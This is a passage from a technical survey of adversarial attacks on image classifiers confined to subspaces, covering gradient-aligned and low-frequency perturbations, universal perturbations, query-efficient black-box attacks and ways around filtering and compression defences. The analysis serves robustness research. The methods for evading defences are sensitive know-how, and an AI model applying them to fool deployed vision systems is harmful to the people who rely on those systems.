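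Losing 90% of V's dimensions is as bad for the attacker as cutting the ℓ∞ limit ε to a tenth. Success still holds up until that point because many of the limits tested were far larger than a full-space attack needed. If a full-space attack already succeeds on nearly every image at a tenth of ε, the attacker can give up 90% of the dimensions and still succeed almost as often. The 10% figure therefore depends on the limits tested and is not a general threshold. If the limit were only just large enough for a full-space attack, losing any dimensions would lower the success rate.

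### Where the exponent comes from

The scaling follows from the linear model. With margin m and gradient w, an attack in V can succeed when m is at most ε‖Uᵀw‖_q, where Uᵀw is the part of w that V leaves available. Suppose V is a random set of k out of d entries. Each entry has a k/d chance of being in the set, so on average

Σ |wᵢ|^q over the chosen entries = (k/d) · Σ |wᵢ|^q over all entries

Taking the q-th root of both sides gives ‖Uᵀw‖_q ≈ (k/d)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q, so the restriction has the same effect as multiplying ε by (k/d)^(1/q). For ℓ∞, this formula gives the exact average. For ℓ2, it is approximate because taking the square root before averaging gives a different result from taking it afterward. The approximation is good when k is large and no small group of entries dominates w.

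Fawzi and colleagues had already proved the ℓ2 version for random subspaces in 2016. For a linear classifier, the smallest adversarial perturbation in a random k-dimensional subspace is, with high probability, close to √(d/k) times as large as the smallest in the full d-dimensional space. Godfrey and colleagues extended the idea to other norms and to success rates. They take the close match as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly near each input. They also compare their account with a prediction by Shafahi and colleagues, based on high-dimensional geometry, that success under ℓ2 would not depend on dim V. They do not consider that prediction refuted, because it was derived through a chain of inequalities and other approximations might have led to a different prediction.

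The formula does not hold for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all entries. Here q is infinite and the exponent is zero, which would mean that removing dimensions does not weaken the attack. But under ℓ1, the best perturbation of a linear model changes only the entry with the largest gradient, so ‖Uᵀw‖_∞ is the largest gradient entry that V contains. How much the attack weakens depends on how much smaller this entry is than the largest overall, which depends on how the entries are distributed.

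Godfrey and colleagues estimate the largest gradient entry by assuming that the entries are normally distributed. Among 150,528 entries, the largest would be about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. Among a random 10% of them, the largest would be about 4.0 standard deviations from zero, which raises the minimum ℓ1 distortion by only 13%. Among a random 1%, it would be about 3.4, which raises the minimum by 32%. On MNIST, this correction brought the success curves closer together for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

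The attack may also have been at fault. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success under ℓ1 sometimes fell as ε grew, which can't happen with an attack that makes full use of its limit. Godfrey and colleagues also tried the step that is correct for a linear model under ℓ1, which changes only the entry with the largest gradient. It did about as well as the original step at small ε, but it did poorly at large ε and failed on ImageNet. They suspect it explored too little, since 16 such steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 entries.

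### Alignment matters more than dimensions

A random subspace holds a share of the gradient's squared length that is roughly proportional to its number of dimensions. A chosen subspace can hold far more. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore describe subspaces by their alignment. They call V adversarially viable, with constants α and τ, if the alignment of the gradient with V is at least α for all but a share τ of inputs. (If V is random, the share is over draws of V as well.)

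For a uniformly random subspace with k of the d dimensions, they show that the alignment is at least √(k/d) − t, except with probability at most 2e^(−t²d/2), for any t between 0 and √(k/d). In high dimensions, the alignment therefore rarely falls far below √(k/d). For example, with d = 150,528 and k = 1,505, √(k/d) is 0.1, and setting t = 0.01 shows that the alignment is at least 0.09, except with probability at most about 0.1%.

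To build a subspace from gradients, the attacker scales the gradient at each of many inputs to unit length, giving vectors η, and averages the matrices ηηᵀ. This is the gradient covariance, here without subtracting the mean. Its eigenvalues add up to 1, and each one is the average share of the squared gradient length that lies along its eigenvector. Let V be the span of the k leading eigenvectors and let s be the sum of their eigenvalues. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that V is viable for any α below √s, with

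τ = (1 − s) / (1 − α²)

The proof uses the fact that the squared alignment averages s and never exceeds 1. If a share τ of inputs have alignments below α, then s is at most τα² + (1 − τ), and solving for τ gives the result.

The table compares the two kinds of subspace in a linear model with d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224-by-224 colour image. The last two rows are based on an assumed share of the gradient, not on measurements.

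| Subspace | Dimensions | Alignment | Least ℓ2 distortion, relative to the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of dimensions | 15,053 | 0.32 | 3.2 times |
| Random, 1% of dimensions | 1,505 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| One random direction | 1 | 0.0026 | 388 times |
| Built from gradients, holding 25% of the squared length | 1,505 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| Built from gradients, holding 90% of the squared length | 1,505 | 0.95 | 1.05 times |

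Restricting the search to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions multiplies the minimum distortion needed by ten, but a subspace of the same size that contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length only doubles it. A random subspace would need about 37,600 dimensions to match that.

These figures are for an image whose own gradient has the stated alignment. Images can differ widely when the average share is 25%. In the worst case, a quarter of the gradients lie entirely inside V and the rest are perpendicular to it. Restricting the attack to V then does no harm on a quarter of the images, but the attack cannot succeed on the others. The theorem's guarantee must hold even in that case, so it is weak at s = 0.25. With α = 0.25, the theorem gives τ = 0.8, which guarantees that alignment for only 20% of inputs. At s = 0.9, it guarantees an alignment of at least 0.5 for 87% of them.

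The method therefore depends on whether the gradients of real networks share a few strong directions across images, and the evidence for this is mixed. In one ablation, *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) built a subspace with 9,024 dimensions using principal component analysis, which also keeps leading linear directions. The attack using this subspace did about as well as the plain baseline and clearly worse than one using an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed representation. A likely explanation is that the gradients lie close to a curved surface, which a flat subspace covers poorly.

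### A lower bound on the fooling rate

Dohmatob and colleagues also show that viability is enough for an attack on some nonlinear models. They consider a classifier with two classes and a single score f, which puts an input x in the positive class when f(x) is above zero. The attacker wants to push positive inputs to zero or below. The fooling rate of V is the share of them that some perturbation in V, of ℓ2 length at most ε, can push across. Besides viability, their main theorem makes three assumptions:

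- The gradient ∇f has length at least β at all but a share γ of the positive inputs.
- Moving any distance within the positive region changes ∇f by at most L times that distance.
- The limit ε is at most αβ/L.

The average fooling rate of V is then at least

P( f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ αε/2 ) − τ − γ

The ratio f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is a linear estimate of the distance from x to the boundary. So the bound counts the inputs whose estimated distance is at most αε/2 and subtracts the two groups of exceptions.

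In a linear model, the attack would reach inputs up to a distance of αε. The factor of ½ allows for curvature. Let p be the length of the gradient's projection onto V, and let the attacker move a distance r against that projection. If the gradient stayed the same, f would fall by pr. Changes in the gradient along the way can reduce this fall by at most Lr²/2, which is at most pr/2 when r ≤ p/L. So f still falls by at least pr/2. For convex f, whose graph never curves downwards, Dohmatob and colleagues prove an upper bound without the ½, so the distance in the lower bound is too small by at most a factor of two.

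Poor alignment lengthens the perturbation that the attack needs and shortens the distance ε over which the theorem holds. Together, these two conditions limit the theorem to inputs whose estimated distance to the boundary is at most α²β/(2L). At an alignment of 0.1, this limit is a hundredth of what it is in the full space. Fawzi and colleagues have a similar condition for random subspaces. With 1% of the dimensions, their result requires a boundary so flat that a ball with a radius of about 500 times the image's distance to the boundary could touch it at any point, from either side, without crossing it. An attack could still succeed on a more sharply curved boundary, but neither result guarantees it.

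ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so networks built from them have gradients that jump and don't meet the smoothness assumption. For these networks, Dohmatob and colleagues prove a similar bound, assuming the gradient stays nearly constant within some radius of each input. They show that this assumption holds for wide ReLU networks whose hidden layers have random weights, but report it only as an observation for fully trained ones.

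They tested the bounds on three small models. Two were ReLU networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, on simulated data with normally distributed inputs and labels from a simple linear rule. One of these networks was untrained, and in the other only the output layer was trained. The third model was a fully trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, that distinguished the MNIST digits 0 and 8. They ran the fast gradient sign method inside random subspaces of several sizes, and it always fooled at least as many inputs as the bound guaranteed. This is a fairly demanding check, since a single gradient step often misses perturbations that a better attack would find.

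They then computed the gradient covariance from 1,000 inputs and used its top eigenvector as one fixed perturbation for a separate test set. On all three models, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with ε. These tests were easy, though, because two classes have only one boundary between them, and a model that has learned a nearly linear rule will have similar gradients everywhere. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a subspace well aligned with the boundary to one rival class may miss the boundary to a nearer one.

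The bound also assumes that the attacker finds the best perturbation in V, so it does not show whether narrowing helps an attack with a limited search budget.

### One direction for all images

The narrowest subspace is a single direction. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) fixes the length and sign as well, so the attacker adds the same vector v to every image. The algorithm makes several passes through a set of training images until v changes the predicted class of enough of them. Whenever v fails on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change the class, adds it to v and projects v back within the permitted distortion limit.

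The resulting vectors, computed from 10,000 training images with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of ImageNet validation images across six networks. Five vectors computed from different orderings of the training images had pairwise normalised inner products of at most 0.1, so there are many good universal directions, nearly perpendicular to one another.

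To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the smallest perturbation they could find for each of many images. Such a perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it reaches it. They scaled the perturbations to unit length, stacked them in a matrix and computed its singular vectors. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance described above, with boundary directions in place of gradients. The singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors, so the boundaries near different images share directions. They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images that they had not used to compute the span, while a random vector of the same length from the full space fooled it on 10%.

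Nobody searched within the subspace, so the 38% measures how good the subspace itself is. A random vector is about as likely to point away from an image's boundary as towards it. If each image had only one boundary that mattered, a random vector could fool the classifier on at most about half of the images.

| Perturbation | Network | Distortion limit | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | CaffeNet | ℓ2, 2,000 | 10% |
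| Random vector from the span of 100 singular vectors | CaffeNet | ℓ2, 2,000 | 38% |
| Universal algorithm, 10,000 images | CaffeNet | ℓ2, 2,000 | 86% |
| Universal algorithm, 10,000 images | VGG-19 | ℓ∞, 10 | 78% |
| Singular vector of a hidden layer, 64 images | VGG-19 | ℓ∞, 10 | 60% |

Using one vector for all images requires much more distortion than perturbing each image separately. Based on figures from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the smallest perturbation for a typical ImageNet image has an ℓ2 length of roughly 50, so a universal vector of length 2,000 is about 40 times as long. In a linear model, a vector of that length needs an alignment of only 1/40, or 0.025, to change the classification. That is about ten times the typical alignment of a random direction, 0.0026, which helps to explain how one vector can work on so many images. To attack a new image, the attacker only has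 to add v.

Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that if the inputs of a class fill a bounded region evenly, a random direction can push most of them out with a perturbation about √d times shorter than a typical input. ImageNet images have a typical ℓ2 length of about 50,000, so on that assumption the bound predicts that a random vector of length 2,000 would move more than 99.9% of images out of their class. The 10% found for random directions is far lower, so real photographs don't fill their regions evenly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise found that image classes are too concentrated to meet the assumptions of such theorems. Adversarial examples still became easier to make as image resolution rose. On one dataset, the mean squared change per pixel in untargeted attacks fell about fifteenfold between resolutions of 64 and 400. The paper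 leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute a universal perturbation directly as a singular vector of a hidden layer's Jacobian, rather than the output's. The Jacobian J holds the derivative of each of the layer's values with respect to each input entry, so Jv approximates how a small perturbation v changes the layer. They choose v to maximise the sum of ‖Jv‖_q^q over a batch of images, with the ℓ∞ norm of v held fixed. The calculation uses no labels or class scores. It relies on the idea that a large disturbance in an early layer will probably change the predicted class.

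For VGG-19 and 64 images, storing J would take about 30 terabytes, so they never form it. They use a version of the power method, a standard way to find leading singular vectors:

1. Start with some vector v and compute Jv for every image in the batch.
2. Raise the size of each entry of Jv to the power q − 1, keeping its sign.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ and add up over the batch, which gives one number per input entry.
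4. Set each entry of v to +1 or −1 according to the sign of that number, and return to step 1.

After about 60 rounds, they multiply v by the distortion limit. If the loss replaces the hidden layer and the batch is a single image, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

With q = 10 and an ℓ∞ limit of 10, singular vectors from the best layers gave fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50, measured on 50,000 images. With q = 5, the rate on VGG-19 rose to about 63%. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19, while in Khrulkov and Oseledets's tests the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20% with 128 images. With its full 10,000 images, however, that algorithm had reached 78% on both VGG networks, so a longer search finds a better direction than the singular vector.

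Dohmatob and colleagues present their eigenvector theorem as a rigorous explanation of this method's success. But the theorem covers gradients of the output score, and a direction that disturbs a hidden layer need not change the class. Among the VGG-16 layers in Khrulkov and Oseledets's table, the one with the largest singular value had a fooling rate of 50%. The best layer for fooling reached 52% with a singular value less than a fifth as large. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later added an ℓ0 limit to the same layer-based objective, which caps the number of entries the universal perturbation can change.

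### A gradient subspace with a few steps per frame

A subspace built in advance should be most useful when the attacker has little time for each input. In *CIVA*, for example, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that receives 64-by-64 colour images and carries an internal state from one frame to the next. The attacker has white-box access, may change each image entry by up to 24/255, and has time for only a few gradient steps before the next frame.

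Before the attack, Wang and colleagues run full-space PGD on a series of frames to lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. They stack the resulting perturbations, which have 12,288 dimensions, and keep the 32 leading singular vectors. A random 32-dimensional subspace would have an alignment of only about 0.05. During the attack, they run PGD on the 32 coefficients, starting from the previous frame's values, and average the new coefficients with the old ones so that the perturbation changes slowly.

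In a simulated walking task, Wang and colleagues' attack cut the agent's total reward by 26%, while MAD, an older attack whose perturbations varied strongly from frame to frame, cut it by less than 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the restricted search is more effective here than searching all pixels frame by frame, and attribute the gain to the combination of the subspace, the search within it and the smoothing.

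The subspace attack's advantage may come less from having fewer dimensions than from its shared subspace and slowly changing coefficients, which keep the perturbation steady. The agent combines information over many frames, so perturbations that keep changing tend to cancel out, and a full-space attack that treats each frame separately doesn't prevent this. UAP-RL, which adds the same perturbation to every frame, reduced the reward by 23%, nearly as much as the 32-dimensional attack. The fairest baseline for judging how much the subspace itself contributes would be a full-space attack with the same smoothing and objective.

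## Keeping only low-frequency perturbations

An attacker who builds a subspace from gradients has to collect them from many images, but the subspace of low-frequency perturbations can be fixed in advance without any gradients. In these perturbations, brightness and colour change gradually across the image. Guo and colleagues chose this subspace because most of what makes a photograph recognisable lies in its low frequencies, which is why JPEG compression can discard so much of the rest. They expected networks trained on photographs to be especially sensitive to smooth changes. If so, the gradient should be better aligned with this subspace than with a random one of the same dimension.

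It does seem much better aligned, but on an ordinary network, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies still increases the distortion a white-box attack needs. The restriction helps mainly in black-box attacks and against defended models.

### How an attack drops the high frequencies

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a d-by-d grid of numbers X as a sum of d² wave patterns. The coefficient Vⱼₖ gives the amount of the pattern that goes through j half-cycles down the image and k half-cycles across it:

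Vⱼₖ = Nⱼ Nₖ · Σₐ Σ_b Xₐ_b · cos[π(a + ½)j/d] · cos[π(b + ½)k/d]

All indices run from 0 to d − 1. The factor Nⱼ is √(1/d) for j = 0 and √(2/d) otherwise, which makes the patterns perpendicular unit vectors. The transform therefore preserves ℓ2 length, and the attacker can invert it exactly.

To keep only low frequencies, the attacker picks a ratio r and keeps the coefficients with both j and k below rd. A 224-by-224 image with r = 1/8 has 28 × 28 such coefficients in each colour channel, or 2,352 in total, which is 1/64 of the original 150,528 dimensions. A gradient attack then works as follows:

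1. Compute g at the current image and transform each of its colour channels.
2. Drop every coefficient of g outside the low-frequency block.
3. Use the remaining ones to update the perturbation's own low-frequency coefficients.
4. Invert the transform to get δ, add it to x, and repeat.

Step 3 is exact. The transform is linear and preserves length, so the coefficients of g are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the coefficients of δ.

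The earlier two-pixel example, with w = (3, 4) and a margin of 5, shows when keeping only low frequencies works. Two pixels have one low-frequency pattern, in which they move together, and one high-frequency pattern, in which they move in opposite directions. Dropping the high-frequency pattern turns the gradient into (3.5, 3.5), which has an alignment of 0.99 with the original, so the least ℓ2 distortion rises only from 1 to 1.01. Keeping only the second pixel raised it to 1.25. But if w were (3, −4), the low-frequency pattern would have an alignment of only 0.14 with the gradient, and the least distortion would be 7.07.

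### The price for the CW attack

Guo and colleagues ran the CW attack in the full space of ImageNet images and in three low-frequency subspaces. They measured distortion by the mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by its number of entries. The last column gives the corresponding ℓ2 length.

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error | Equivalent ℓ2 length |
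|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full space) | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.05 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.23 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.92 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.85 |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the squared error was 2.5 times that of the attack using all dimensions, which makes the perturbation 1.58 times as long. In a linear model, that increase implies an alignment of about 0.63 between the gradient and the subspace, so the subspace would hold roughly 40% of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace of the same size would hold about 1.6% and would require a perturbation eight times as long as the one using all dimensions.

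The true share may well be lower than 40%, because the full-space attack probably overshot its optimum by more than the restricted one did. Its equivalent length of 2.05 is more than four times the mean of 0.469 that Rony and colleagues reported for long, untargeted CW runs on ImageNet. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, because the networks and images differ and a few large perturbations can dominate a mean of squares. But the full-space attack is also more likely to overshoot because, at the same learning rate, Adam's first step is eight times as long in the full space as in the 2,352-dimensional one. If the full-space attack did overshoot more, the restriction lengthens the perturbation by more than the measured 58%.

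In the last two rows, reducing r from 1/16 to 1/32 cut the success rate from 95.5% to 56%, yet the mean squared error also fell slightly. The lower error can't be a real improvement, because the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. Guo and colleagues do not say which images the mean covers, but the harder ones most likely dropped out of it.

### Fewer queries for black-box attacks

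A black-box attacker often has to try random directions, and restricting them to low frequencies makes each one more likely to cause a misclassification. Guo and colleagues added random noise of a fixed ℓ2 length to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how often a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Noise with r around 1/8 caused the most misclassifications, and noise from the full space caused the fewest.

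The linear model roughly explains this. A random direction in a k-dimensional subspace typically changes the margin in proportion to the alignment divided by √k. At r = 1/8, the alignment falls to about 0.63 of its full-space value and √k falls to an eighth, so a random low-frequency vector moves the margin about five times as far as a random full-space vector. This calculation shouldn't be taken too literally, since it would favour r = 1/16 slightly over r = 1/8.

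The boundary attack relies on such random trials and needs only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified noise image and moves towards the original photograph. At each step it adds random noise, moves slightly closer to the original, and keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it. Guo and colleagues replaced the noise with low-frequency noise and chose r for each image with Hyperband, a search procedure that starts runs with several values of r and repeatedly drops the less successful half.

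The median number of queries needed to bring the squared error below 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128, but part of that saving comes from another change. The original attack makes two queries per iteration, one of them to adjust the size of the noise. Guo and colleagues fixed that size in the low-frequency version, which halved the queries per iteration. Apart from this halving, the saving is a factor of about 1.8. They found a large fixed size helpful in the low-frequency version but did not report a full-space version with a fixed size, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

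Guo and colleagues' second test is cleaner because it changes only the noise in the natural evolution strategies (NES) attack. NES estimates the gradient of a loss that the attacker can query. It adds many random noise vectors to the image, one at a time, and averages the vectors, weighting each by the loss it produces. The test restricted this noise to low frequencies with r = 1/2, which leaves a quarter of the dimensions. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and at most 100,000 queries, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The mean ℓ2 distortion was almost the same, at 6.85 and 6.92.

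So restricting the search can raise the success rate within a fixed budget, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues claimed, though here it did not lower the distortion. The full-space attack had to estimate 150,528 gradient entries from a limited number of noisy measurements, which an attacker who can compute the gradient does not need to do.

### Low frequencies or fewer dimensions

These results don't show whether the low frequencies matter or whether any smaller space would do. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested this with four masks that kept equal numbers of frequency coefficients: the lowest, the middle, the highest, and a random selection. For 299-by-299 images, a typical mask kept 128² of the 299² coefficients in each channel, or about 18%.

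They attacked 1,000 images with the momentum iterative method, which steps along the sign of a running average of gradients and had won the attack contest at NeurIPS 2017. Untargeted attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and ran for one or ten iterations. Targeted attacks had a limit of 32/255 and ran for ten. The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so the number of dimensions can't explain its advantage. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave similar results to the low-frequency mask.

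Against the attack with no mask, the results depended on the model:

| Target model | Effect of keeping only low frequencies |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, untargeted, 1 iteration | Higher success |
| Adversarially trained, untargeted, 10 iterations | No gain |
| Adversarially trained, targeted, 10 iterations | Higher success |
| Cleanly trained | Lower success |
| Transfer from one cleanly trained model to another | No gain |
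| Untargeted transfer to defended models | Much higher success |

Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks did about equally well on models trained with adversarial examples and on models trained only on ordinary images. The unconstrained attack did much worse on the adversarially trained models, which gave the low-frequency attack its advantage. Sharma and colleagues infer that adversarial training made models less vulnerable to most perturbations but did little against low-frequency ones.

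In a linear model, no masked step could beat the fast gradient sign step within the same ℓ∞ limit. With a single iteration, a masked step did beat it on the adversarially trained model, so that model's gradient at the original image was a poor guide over a distance of 16/255. With ten untargeted iterations, the unconstrained attack could recompute the gradient and adjust its direction, and the masked attack's advantage disappeared.

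*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) cites work suggesting that adversarially trained models rely more on low-frequency information. If so, their gradients would be better aligned with the low-frequency subspace, and restricting the search to that subspace would discard less of the gradient. But better alignment alone can't explain why the restricted attack beats the unconstrained one. The full-space search must also be missing perturbations that the restricted search finds.

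On CIFAR-10, the restriction only made the attack less effective. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model with ten iterations and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The model misclassified 12.9% of test images without any attack.

| Coefficients kept per channel | Share of dimensions | White-box success | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from a cleanly trained model |
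|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's small images, which lack a rich range of frequencies. But the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models were also adversarially trained in different ways, and PGD training may have left fewer smooth perturbations for the attack to find. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

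The low-frequency perturbations were also easier to see. At a limit of 16/255, people could see them when the mask kept 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer, but could not see the unconstrained perturbations. The objects were still recognisable. A comparison at equal ℓ∞ distortion therefore favours the low-frequency attack. Its advantage on defended models would be smaller if both attacks had to be equally hard to see, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure by how much.

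### Getting past filters and compression

Many defences of the time cleaned the image before passing it to the network. Guo and colleagues tested two of them, compressing the image as a JPEG at quality 75 and reducing each colour value to 3 bits. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version brought the mean squared error down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, and it used no information about which defence was in place.

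Compression removes little of a low-frequency perturbation. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which describes a way to protect photographs from deepfake generators, found that after JPEG compression at quality 50, the lowest frequencies of a signal kept at least 95% of their energy, while the highest kept only 56.5%. Filtering has a similar effect on radio signals. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), four standard attacks each fooled a signal classifier more than 90% of the time, but a low-pass filter reduced their success rates by 48 to 53 percentage points. The filter reduced the success rate of an attack confined to the signal's own frequency band by only 2.67 points.

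In the linear model, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies doesn't weaken the attack if a filter P removes all the high frequencies before the image reaches the network. A perturbation δ then changes the margin by w·Pδ, which equals Pw·δ, so the gradient of the filter and network together is Pw. This gradient lies entirely in the low-frequency subspace, so its alignment is 1. An attacker who can differentiate through the filter will find Pw without any restriction. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter, or can't compute its gradient, can get much the same benefit by dropping the high frequencies from the perturbation.

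Sharma and colleagues tested the second kind of attacker against the four best defences from the 2017 contest, which placed a trained denoiser, random resizing, geometric transformations or median smoothing in front of an adversarially trained network. They computed perturbations on the network alone, then tried them on the whole system. The low-frequency attack succeeded far more often than the unconstrained one, both with and without a target class. It succeeded as often with the winning defence, the denoiser, as without it. Untargeted low-frequency perturbations computed on other models also transferred much better, averaged over 20 pairs of source and target models, but targeted transfer failed with both attacks.

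*MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that common attacks concentrate their perturbations in high frequencies. It proposes a defence that targets its noise at the frequency bands most exposed to attack and spares low-frequency content. A low-frequency attack would be an obvious test of this defence, because a smooth perturbation should receive less of the noise.

### Limits fitted to each image

A fixed mask is the same for every photograph, although fine grain that is obvious in a clear sky would be hard to notice in grass. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) instead adapts the perturbation to the image. The method links neighbouring pixels and gives a link more weight when the two pixels have similar colours. Smoothing then makes the changes to strongly linked pixels more similar, so δ becomes smooth in flat areas but can still change sharply at an edge.

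The attack optimises an unsmoothed variable z and sets δ to the smoothed version of z. The smoothing is an invertible linear map, so the attack can still reach every perturbation, as it can with the gradient scaling of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, but it reaches rough patterns slowly. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean ℓ2 distortion of the successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
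|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 | 95%, 6.43 |
| CW with smoothing | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 | 75%, 6.22 |
| PGD | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 | 100%, 3.89 |
| PGD with smoothing | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 | 69%, 7.86 |

Smoothing cut the CW attack's distortion by 39% on both cleanly trained networks, with almost no loss of success. This surprised Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, who had expected the extra constraint to make the attack worse. But plain PGD had much less distortion than either version of CW, so much smaller perturbations existed in the full space. Adding smoothing to PGD made it worse on every measure. Smoothing probably helped CW by correcting some of the damage from its learning rate of 0.1, which makes Adam's steps very long on images of this size.

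On the adversarially trained network, smoothing lowered the CW attack's mean distortion slightly, from 6.43 to 6.22, but its success rate fell from 95% to 75%, so the lower mean is not evidence of an improvement. The result seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that smooth perturbations are especially effective on such networks. However, the two papers limit distortion under different norms, and perturbations whose smoothness follows the image's edges are not necessarily low-frequency.

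According to Doshisha University, IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then uses the discrete cosine transform to shape it so that its spectrum follows that of the input image. An image with a lot of fine texture would therefore allow more high-frequency change than a smooth one. The university says this improves spectral fidelity, meaning that the altered image's spectrum stays closer to the original's. This could make the attack harder to detect, but it doesn't imply a higher success rate or less distortion.

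### Whether the advantage persists

In work from 2026, low-frequency perturbations have the clearest advantage when the attacker has few queries. The evidence for white-box attacks is weaker. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with perturbations limited to 8/255. On 400 samples, low-frequency PGD succeeded 79.0% of the time and high-frequency PGD 82.3%, whereas low frequencies had beaten high ones on the cleanly trained classifier from 2019. Both attacks were strong, though, and a tighter limit might have shown a larger difference between them.

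Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) object in *Frame the adversary* that designers of frequency attacks choose their masks without a theory of which frequencies to use. They build perturbations from Gabor patterns, which are short waves, each with a position, an orientation and a frequency. Their attack runs PGD inside the set δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M comes from these patterns. The perturbation can still point in any direction, but it reaches the limit at a smaller size in some directions than in others.

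Kouni and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often and transfers better than existing pixel-based and frequency-based attacks, including on models from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks. But they gave the other attacks a limit of 8/255 and their own attack a rescaled limit under its own norm. The higher success rate could come from a better choice of directions or from a more generous limit, so it doesn't show whether the 2019 result holds for current robust models. Researchers could check this directly by repeating the test with equal-sized masks on those models, using enough iterations for the unconstrained attack to converge.

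The black-box evidence is more detailed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attack models that return only their top label. They use the image's own spectrum to choose a starting direction, which takes no queries:

1. Divide the image into small blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and transform each block.
2. For every frequency and colour channel, compute the standard deviation of the coefficient across blocks.
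3. Draw random coefficients with these standard deviations, invert the transform, and keep only the sign of each entry.

The result is a pattern of +1s and −1s with large patches of equal sign, because natural images vary most at low frequencies. The attack finds how far it must move along this pattern to change the label. It then flips the signs of whole patches and keeps the flips that shorten that distance. Treating each patch as a unit reduces the search from about 150,000 entries to 6,000–20,000 patches, depending on the block size.

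The method assumes that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image. The evidence for this varies by model. In the brightness channel, Liu and colleagues found a correlation between sensitivity and variation of 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. For an ordinary ResNet-50 it was only 0.03, even though all three models were most sensitive to brightness.

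Even so, the starting pattern worked well on the ResNet-50, reaching the boundary at a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, against 0.363 for Gaussian noise. A simple pattern that alternates between long runs of positive and negative signs, ignoring the image's spectrum, had a mean of 0.108 and a median almost as low as the spectral pattern's. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from large patches of equal sign, with less from matching the spectrum.

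With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 50 queries, the full attack succeeded on 55.0% of images against the ResNet-50, while ADBA, the strongest earlier method at most budgets, succeeded on 22.5%. At 1,000 queries the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%, and at 5,000 both were 100%. The restriction made the search faster but did not improve the success rate once the query budget was large enough.

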